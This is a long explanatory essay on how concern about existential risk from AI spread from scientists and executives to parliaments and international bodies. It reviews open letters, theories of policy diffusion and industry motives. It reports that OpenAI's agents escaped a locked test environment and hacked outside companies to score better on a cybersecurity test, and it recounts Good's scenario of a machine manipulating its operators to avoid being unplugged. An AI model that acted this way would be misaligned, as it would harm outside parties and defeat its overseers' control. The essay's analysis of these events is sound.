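# How Concern about Advanced AI Spread from Scientists and Executives to Parliaments and Intergovernmental Bodies

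## The concern, the people who carried it, and how ideas reach institutions

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Until about 2014, the people who took it seriously were mostly a small circle of philosophers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers. Since then, famous scientists and the heads of technology companies have voiced the same concern, and parliaments, governments and intergovernmental organisations have debated it, studied it and in a few places passed laws to address it. How the idea spread is a separate question from whether it is true, since legislatures have acted on false ideas before and taken decades to act on sound ones.

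### What the concern claims

The argument has several steps, and a person can accept the early ones and reject the rest. It begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The most discussed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, those successors do the same, and human researchers fall behind. The next step concerns goals. Engineers give a system an objective that only roughly describes what they want, and a capable enough system exploits the gap between the two. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, made this case to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023, in testimony collected in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). He argued that a goal amounts to a survival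 objective if it implies that the system must keep running, and that a powerful system that exploits a loophole in its goals could do severe, unforeseen damage.

In 1970, the British statistician I. J. Good considered whether people could stop a clever machine by pulling the plug. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, prefer older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reprints the passage. Loss of control generally means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Extinction is the worst possible result, and it is easy to confuse the two. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments including those of the United States and China signed in 2023, refers to "unintended issues of control" but does not mention extinction.

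Existential risk differs from other public worries about AI in its timing and in who does the harm. Biased hiring software, lost jobs and machine-written misinformation exist now, so researchers can count cases, and in each case somebody chose to use the system. Existential risk offers no cases to count, and the AI system itself is supposed to do the damage. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that the usual formula for risk, the size of the loss times its probability, is little help when the loss is all of humanity and the probability is a guess. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found bold claims with thin support, many comparisons of machines with people, and little about companies, infrastructure or politics. Their sample leaves out the blogs, books and commentaries where, by their own account, most of the debate takes place, so the findings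 cover only a small part of the literature, and perhaps not the best part.

Many critics object less to the argument than to the attention it takes from other problems. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the concern speculative ideology and contrasts it with job losses, bias and concentrated computing power, which the paper treats as urgent and demonstrable. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, takes superintelligence seriously but thinks its theorists treat a political problem as a technical one. He says they ask how to match a machine's goals to its programmer's but never question the economy in which firms build the machine. Researchers are divided along similar lines. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network study of more than 6,000 papers, found that "safety" researchers, who come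 from the existential-risk tradition, and "ethics" researchers, who study present harms, mostly work within their own groups.

Misuse is also distinct from loss of control. In 2024 four US senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, warned that advanced AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. A human would still be in charge in such a catastrophe, and a government can legislate against misuse without taking a position on superintelligence. Officials tend to group both dangers under frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a law on frontier AI is not necessarily about loss of control.

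### From Good to Bostrom

The fear that machines will take over is older than the computer. Muehlhauser's timeline starts with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 proposed destroying every machine before machines became the superior race, and goes on to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote of a catastrophe in which machines would dominate, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the passage as a precursor to today's debate.

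Good's version was the one that lasted. He had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, and in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than any person at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was hopeful in his first sentence, writing that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine, though people now cite the paper as a warning. He called the machine the last invention that people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out that condition. In 1970 he proposed an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

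The association Good had wanted did not form, and the idea passed to novelists and enthusiasts. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it through Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author who declared a technological "singularity" inevitable in 1983 and set out the case in a paper for NASA ten years later. From 1991, many of the arguments took shape on the extropians mailing list, whose early archive was private. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came closest to what Good had wanted. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written by its staff, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, defined the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion through research, education and conferences.

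This circle was marginal, but the belief that human-level AI would come was fairly respectable. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* described a field in which only a small minority pursued general AI directly and everyone else worked on specific problems. Yet when they surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a one-in-ten chance by 2022. Part of the sample came from conferences on general AI, which will have pulled the dates forward. Still, hardly anyone treated the arrival of such machines as a danger that called for work in the present.

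Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Most of its ideas were decades old, but the academic press, the Oxford affiliation and the presentation in a single orderly volume were new. Brundage (2015) judged it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it. Fisher and Severini credit the book with a huge influence on elite opinion. That seems right as a description of who read it, but it is harder to say whether those readers then influenced any institution.

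### The people who carried it

An elite opinion leader is a person whose scientific standing, office, wealth or fame prompts others to take up an issue. Politicians rely heavily on such people on AI because few politicians can check the technical claims. Fisher and Severini observe that policy leaders have often deferred to AI experts, partly because no regulation will work without the leading companies and laboratories.

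AI pioneers have the strongest claim to be heard. Geoffrey Hinton was the most cited researcher in computer and cognitive science when he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Representative Don Beyer said that as long as thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" worry about the end of humanity, Congress cannot ignore it. But someone can know how neural networks learn without knowing how a machine that does not yet exist will behave, or what societies will do with it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejects the worry. Hinton has attributed the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to temperament, adding that he is "mildly depressed".

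Newspaper readers recognise famous scientists from other fields, of whom the physicist Stephen Hawking was the best known, and these scientists usually have no commercial stake in AI. However, they have not done research on AI, so their authority comes from their reputation in other fields.

Company heads are in nearly the opposite position. Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Sam Altman of OpenAI can speak about systems that outsiders have never seen, and they have the money and staff to follow up a conversation, but their motives attract the most suspicion. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some of them of wanting regulatory barriers that would protect a cartel of approved vendors from new competitors, though as an AI investor he has his own interest in light regulation. Bareis and colleagues suspect strategic opportunism, in which people make alarming claims about AI to gain attention,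 power and venture capital. They go too far, though, when they count Andreessen among those who brought the existential-risk agenda into US policymaking, since he dismisses the people who hold the concern as naive or self-interested. Pueyo offers a simpler reason why rich people might worry. In his thought experiment, machines take over the functions of managers and owners too, and wealth does not protect anyone.

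Commentators, including philosophers, popular historians and bloggers, have time to make a long argument readable and don't need an employer's permission to publish it, but they also answer to no one if they are wrong. Some critics, including Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, also see an ideology behind them and trace the concern about advanced AI to a group of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

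Former officials, such as the late Henry Kissinger, who wrote about AI in his last years, know which office can act on a problem and can reach the person who holds it. Their technical views are second-hand, and some hold paid posts in the industry. They may be especially useful as brokers, meaning people or organisations that connect groups which otherwise have little contact, in this case laboratories and ministries.

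### Four accounts of how ideas reach institutions

Two-step flow is the theory that ideas reach most people through opinion leaders and not directly from the media. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet proposed it in *The People's Choice* (1944), after following voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the presidential campaign of 1940. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed it in *Personal Influence* (1955), for which interviewers asked some 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, whose advice they took on groceries, fashion, films and public affairs. The influential people were mostly friends, relatives and neighbours, and those who influenced others on fashion did not usually influence them on politics. The theory fits AI imperfectly, because the prominent scientists who warn legislators about it are not usually their friends or neighbours. It can still be tested on legislators. If it holds,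 they should take up the concern after contact with people they trust, and say so. If they respond directly to the media instead, they should speak about AI more when it is in the news more.

Haas (1992), writing about international negotiations in *Introduction*, describes an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and advise governments on it. Its members must share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of what counts as knowledge, and a policy project. Officials who do not understand a problem cannot tell where their country's interest lies, so they ask specialists to interpret it for them. If the specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence lasts longer. In Haas's own case, the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists framed the threat before negotiations began and identified policies to meet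 it. Scientists employed by industry stood by their findings, although this went against their company's immediate interest.

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that AI safety has become such a community, held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and for a time by money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Measured against Haas's list, the case is decent but incomplete. Members share values and a rough account of cause and effect, but they agree less on policy, and outsiders dispute their ways of testing claims, especially forecasting. Their disagreements may not disqualify them, since Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who shaped nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against their rivals. Cross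 (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, warns that research on such communities has looked too narrowly at scientists, and at one case at a time.

John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), gave more weight to luck and timing. He concluded from interviews with health and transport specialists in Washington that problems, proposals and political moods develop separately, and that change comes when they briefly meet, in what he called a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs invest time and reputation in getting an issue and a remedy onto the political agenda, and have the remedy ready when the window opens. One of Kingdon's examples is Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota physician who was promoting prepaid group medical care in 1970, just as the Nixon administration was looking for an answer to rising medical costs. In 1973 Congress passed a law to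 support such plans. If the theory applies to AI, similar warnings should fail in one year and succeed in another because of an event such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The last account concerns the pattern of contacts. Granovetter (1973) showed that weak ties, the acquaintances who link separate circles, carry news further than close friendships do, because close friends mostly tell one another what they have already heard. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, limited this to simple contagion, which needs only one exposure. Complex contagion needs confirmation from several contacts. Their examples are risky social movements, avant-garde fashions and unproven technologies. Hardly anybody joins a dangerous protest because one acquaintance mentioned it. Complex contagion therefore depends on the width of the bridge between two groups,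 roughly the number of overlapping contacts across it, and a single long tie is not enough. However, *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found that long ties speed up complex contagion too if people occasionally adopt something with less confirmation than they normally require. The distinction still fits legislatures. A member can repeat a phrase about extinction after hearing it once, but would rarely vote for a costly law on the word of one visitor.

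### How far a body has gone

Influence needs to be measured on a scale because discussing a concern is very different from legislating on it. A "stage of uptake" is how far a body has gone in responding to the concern.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence that places a body there |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Someone raises loss of control, superintelligence or extinction in the body's proceedings | A speech, question or debate transcript |
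| Inquiry | The body sets out to examine the concern | Terms of reference, a hearing on the subject, a committee report |
| Expert body | The body creates or funds a standing group to work on it | A founding document whose remit covers the concern, with staff or a budget |
| Political commitment | Leaders or members promise to act, without legal force | A declaration, resolution or set of principles that the body has adopted |
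| Binding rule | The law obliges someone to do something about it | A legal text in force, with a duty and a means of enforcement |

Each stage demands more of a body than the one before, though bodies can skip stages or go backwards. A mention counts only as a mention, however senior the speaker, as when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a campaign group's phrase about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. A bill does not count as a rule unless it becomes law. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, helped draft California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of AI models. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

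### Why sequence is weak evidence

A warning followed by action does not show that the warning caused the action, even when the dates line up closely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes from expert alarm in 2023 to new institutions by 2025 and concludes that the perceived cost of losing control is "a concrete driver of state policy". That may be true, but ChatGPT could have alarmed the experts and the ministers independently. A government that had already decided to act might invite witnesses who agreed with it. It might also want a national AI institute for reasons of industry or prestige and give safety as the public reason. The concern had also appeared in the press earlier. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises work by Fast and Horvitz, who studied thirty years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI.

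Haas saw the same difficulty and called the remedy "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the members of the community and their beliefs, traces their contacts with decision makers over time, asks what other outcomes were credible, and tests rival explanations. Documents sometimes help a good deal. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a set of initiatives on AI governance, cited the scientists' warning and said it must be taken seriously. His citation is much better evidence than a date because it shows which authority he chose to invoke, though it does not show that he would have stayed silent without the warning.

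Haas's most demanding test compares countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. That test is hard to run on AI because the best-known warnings were public, in English and available to every government at once. A researcher can instead compare bodies by how much private access experts had to them, and check whether those with more contact went further than the others. Such contact includes giving evidence, sitting on the advisory board and drafting the text.

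## Public warnings and open letters, 2014 to 2026

Experts give governments much of their advice on AI in private, but open letters, interviews and resignations are public, so it is fairly easy to establish who said what and when. Many sympathisers will refuse to sign an open letter that describes a specific danger and remedy, because they object to some detail. A vaguer letter attracts more signatures but gives a government less to act on. Between 2014 and 2026 organisers tried both approaches, addressing researchers at first, then AI companies and later governments.

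### Hawking, Musk and Gates

In May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They were responding to the film *Transcendence*, in which a scientist uploads his mind to a computer. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. Hawking made his best-known remark that December, when the BBC asked him about an upgrade to the software he used to communicate and he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

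Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like summoning a demon, and said he was coming to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. Bill Gates said on Reddit in January 2015 that he too was worried about superintelligence, though he expected a few decades of useful, less intelligent machines first. Nobody had organised these remarks, and only Musk suggested that governments should act.

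### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

Tegmark and four others, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and it has produced most of the large open letters since then. In January 2015 the institute held a meeting of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico, closed to journalists, and soon afterwards published a letter on research priorities. The signatories recommended more research to make AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

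More than 8,000 people eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, including Hawking, Musk, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The letter mentions huge benefits and "potential pitfalls", but the possibility of losing control of superintelligent machines appears only in a longer accompanying document. LeCun could therefore sign without conceding anything he now denies. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by July it had awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 research projects. The signatories had made only a modest request of researchers and donors, and it was met.

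Pueyo noticed that recognised scholars and industry figures were beginning to endorse the idea of superintelligence, and considered efforts to keep the public out of the subject technocratic. The closed-door meeting in Puerto Rico fits that complaint, although scientists who feared ridicule had some reason to want privacy.

In January 2017 the institute held a second meeting at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers collected candidate principles from existing reports, asked the participants to revise them, and kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. Most cover matters such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity, and five concern the longer term. One of the five is that systems that improve themselves recursively must be subject to "strict safety and control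 measures", which it does not specify. Another, which begins "There being no consensus", is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Believers and sceptics could both accept this principle because it left their disagreement open.

Over a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles. In August 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting all 23. The resolution counts as a political commitment on the scale of uptake, but it was not binding, and a legislator could have voted for it out of concern about privacy rather than advanced AI.

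### The pause letter, Hinton and the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the most specific of the major letters in its demands. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter had more than a thousand signatures at launch and eventually over 30,000, including those of Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute had not checked all of the early signatures. LeCun was listed for a time and had to announce that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise.

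The letter's reasons were much less specific than its demand. It listed machine-written propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so people with quite different worries could sign. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, signed although his immediate worry was what he called mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems in very wide use.

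No leading laboratory paused. Altman objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause would help. Amodei (2026) gave a fuller objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that nobody in 2023 knew what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, he wrote, so studying their safety was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about technical research but a weaker one about government, because the letter also called for using the time to build regulators and shared safety rules, and that work did not depend on how capable the models were. Musk's signature lost some of its force when it emerged that he had incorporated a rival AI company in the same month.

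Hinton did not sign. He had not wanted to criticise Google or its competitors in public while he worked at Google. He announced his departure in the *New York Times* on 1 May 2023. Miotti (2025) writes in *Taking control* that he quit to warn about the extinction risks from AI. Hinton gave a slightly narrower reason, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He also said he used to think that machines cleverer than people were thirty to fifty years away, or more, but no longer thought so.

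Hinton offered no detailed policy. People took his resignation seriously because he was criticising his own life's work, some of which he said he regretted. At 75 he gave up less by resigning than a younger researcher would have, but he had nothing obvious to gain.

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement followed on 30 May. The signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and more than 300 others, as well as Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, none of whom had signed the pause letter. The centre's page, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the short text is meant to make this easier. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that he wanted experts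 who disagreed about particular risks and remedies to be able to sign together, and that many of them had previously expressed their concern only in private.

The sentence attracted signatories more successfully than the pause letter had, but it left out most of what a legislator would need, such as how extinction might happen, how likely it is and what anybody should do about it. Others supplied the missing parts. Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the sentence at the start of a paper that looks ahead to the 2023 Bletchley summit, then proposes a single multinational project for advanced AI and a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any model. He sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly what he thinks training ChatGPT took. The heads of three companies whose business is training larger models had signed the sentence, but they had not agreed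 to anything like these measures.

### A ban, a brake and a resignation

In June 2024, employees of AI companies began to use open letters too. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to protect people who report dangers. They listed loss of control and possible extinction among those dangers, but their requests concerned employment terms, which a company could change without agreeing that AI might cause extinction.

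In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. They spanned a wider political range than the supporters of any earlier letter, and included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

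A ban goes further than a six-month pause, but non-specialists may have found it easier to support because it would not take away anything they already used. The demand is now clearer, but the conditions are vague. The statement does not specify who would measure a scientific consensus, or how a regulator would distinguish a project to build superintelligence from one to build a better chatbot.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, also widened the coalition by recruiting organisations. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed it, alongside campaign groups such as Pause AI. Politicians who don't care what physicists think about AI may still listen to a teachers' union, because its members vote.

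These warnings gained a much larger audience in the summer because of an incident at OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents did this to score better on a cybersecurity test. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but people who warned about loss of control could now point to an actual incident.

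Altman, until then a leading advocate of speed, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies that build frontier models, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival laboratory. A copy of the first day's list, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names even though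 leaders of some of their companies had signed.

The organisers must have begun collecting names before publication day, and perhaps before OpenAI's disclosure. The Hugging Face incident therefore helps more to explain why the letter found an audience than why it was written.

The blogger Zvi reproduces most of the letter's text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories see a real risk that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everybody down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories want the ability to slow development,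 not a stop or a pause, and that they disagree with one another.

Much depends on what "pace" means, and readers have interpreted it to suit themselves. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when a country's developers may build AI above a specified capability level, which would require strict regulation. OpenAI's statement in support of the letter, which Zvi also quotes, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future", so a company could agree with it and carry on as before. Still, the request was more usable than the 2023 extinction statement, because it had an addressee and proposed a task that a government could fund. The signatories also could not be dismissed as celebrities from other fields.

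In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His post reached far more people than the letter had. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that the post had more than 100 million views and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

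Coxon had no Nobel Prize and hardly fits the definition of an elite opinion leader, except that he had worked inside one of the two companies. His claim was partly about what his colleagues believed, and they were able to contradict him. His success is also some evidence against the idea that warnings spread because the person giving them is famous. He was little known, but he had inside knowledge and spoke weeks after an alarming event, and he had a wider reach than most famous scientists ever get.

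### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei had been issuing warnings for years. Miotti cites a 2023 interview in which he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay saying that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggested that governments moved too slowly by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

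Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, asks the companies to slow down as well. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents, more capable but with no worse aims, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast is his own, and he does not explain how he arrived at the timeframe.

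His plan has three steps, which become vaguer as more parties have to agree. First, Anthropic immediately committed to letting outside evaluators work in its offices, with access much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments because competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting model training.

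Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, but he saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also lists Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as supporters. Nadella added that a handful of firms must not control the technology. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres at the time, which made his endorsement less independent than it looked.

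Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that the industry did not need to slow down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He said companies already have a strong incentive to make their models safe, because people will not use agents that disobey them, and he cited Meta's delay of its Muse agent as proof. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs, said that a company should stop when it finds a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

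Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that customers notice, but less well for the Hugging Face incident, where the agents escaped from a test that involved no customers. Huang's rule has a similar weakness, since it relies on the company to notice a fault in time.

Investors were mostly unmoved, although several large AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 per cent after the essay. In Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), the analyst Gene Munster compared the likely effect to slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195. The plan also needed governments to cooperate, but at first they were unhelpful. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Less than two weeks later, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint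 in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted practical solutions.

In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went into more detail, outlining a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators to their offices. The law would also limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors, so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete, and slow progress at the frontier more generally. Amodei still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risks very small. The criticism is fair, because the entire case for building the technology slowly rather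 than not at all depends on that assertion.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also published an article supporting new limits on the most powerful systems. 24.kg's *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом* covers the article and reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### Dissent from people of equal standing

For every kind of person who has issued a warning, someone with similar credentials rejects it. Among the AI pioneers, LeCun considers talk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because people will get nearly all their information through AI. If he is right, a law that only a few large companies can afford to obey would increase that danger.

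Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that the problem was too distant, not that it could never arise, so someone who thinks AI has advanced much faster than Ng expected could accept his reasoning and reject his conclusion. In April 2023 he and LeCun held a public discussion to argue against the six-month pause.

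Timnit Gebru objects on other grounds. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper she co-wrote about large language models, was cited in the pause letter's first footnote. Within days, she and her co-authors replied that the harms of AI are real and present and come from the people and companies that deploy it. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and distracts from exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. They disagreed with the letter's reasons but supported some of its proposals, such as labels for machine-made media, and they also wanted regulation.

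Marcus falls between the groups. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, but he signed the pause letter and has campaigned for a strong international regulator. His case shows that politicians can infer little about which policies someone supports from that person's opinion on extinction.

Opponents have organised their own letters. In July 2023 the British computing society BCS published a letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, that called AI a force for good and denied that it was an existential threat. That October, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a statement arguing that openness makes AI safer, which LeCun and Ng signed. Willison describes a letter from the summer of 2026 that defended models anyone may download. Anthropic did not sign it. The BCS letter had about as many signatories as "Pacing the Frontier", but few people remember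 it, which suggests that the number of signatories matters less than who they are and whether the message is frightening.

### Do executives warn in order to advertise?

In October 2023, Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open models. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. A related suspicion is that companies make their products seem more impressive by calling them dangerous. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay partly as a positioning statement.

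By September there were more grounds for the suspicion. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Nikesh Arora, head of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, called the pacing campaign "a ninja move". Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block supported independent evaluators but opposed limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves, arguing that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective".

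Hinton replied to Ng at the time that his own departure from Google was a data point that did not fit the conspiracy theory. The same argument applies to Bengio and most of the academics who signed the letters, but not to the executives.

In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. Amodei was researching AI risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Neither man can have invented the worry to sell a product he did not yet have, although both may have found it useful later.

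What a company gives up is better evidence of its motives than the timing of its warnings. Altman told *Fortune* on the day of Amodei's essay that a share sale by OpenAI that year would be "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety, and a company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to offer outside evaluators wide access. But Anthropic's six-week delay is short, and the company went ahead with its own share sale. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha defends Amodei as someone who feels a genuine obligation to describe what he sees coming. That may well be true, but Ojha bases it on an impression of Amodei's prose.

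Some of the harshest critics are angry because they believe the warnings. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) describes a "misanthropic statement" against Anthropic's share sale, signed in November by at least 80 researchers, executives and academics, including Tegmark and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement in public while racing to build it first. Tegmark claims that its leaders describe the same work to investors as their competitive advantage. If he is right, the executives may be sincere about the danger and still be misleading someone.

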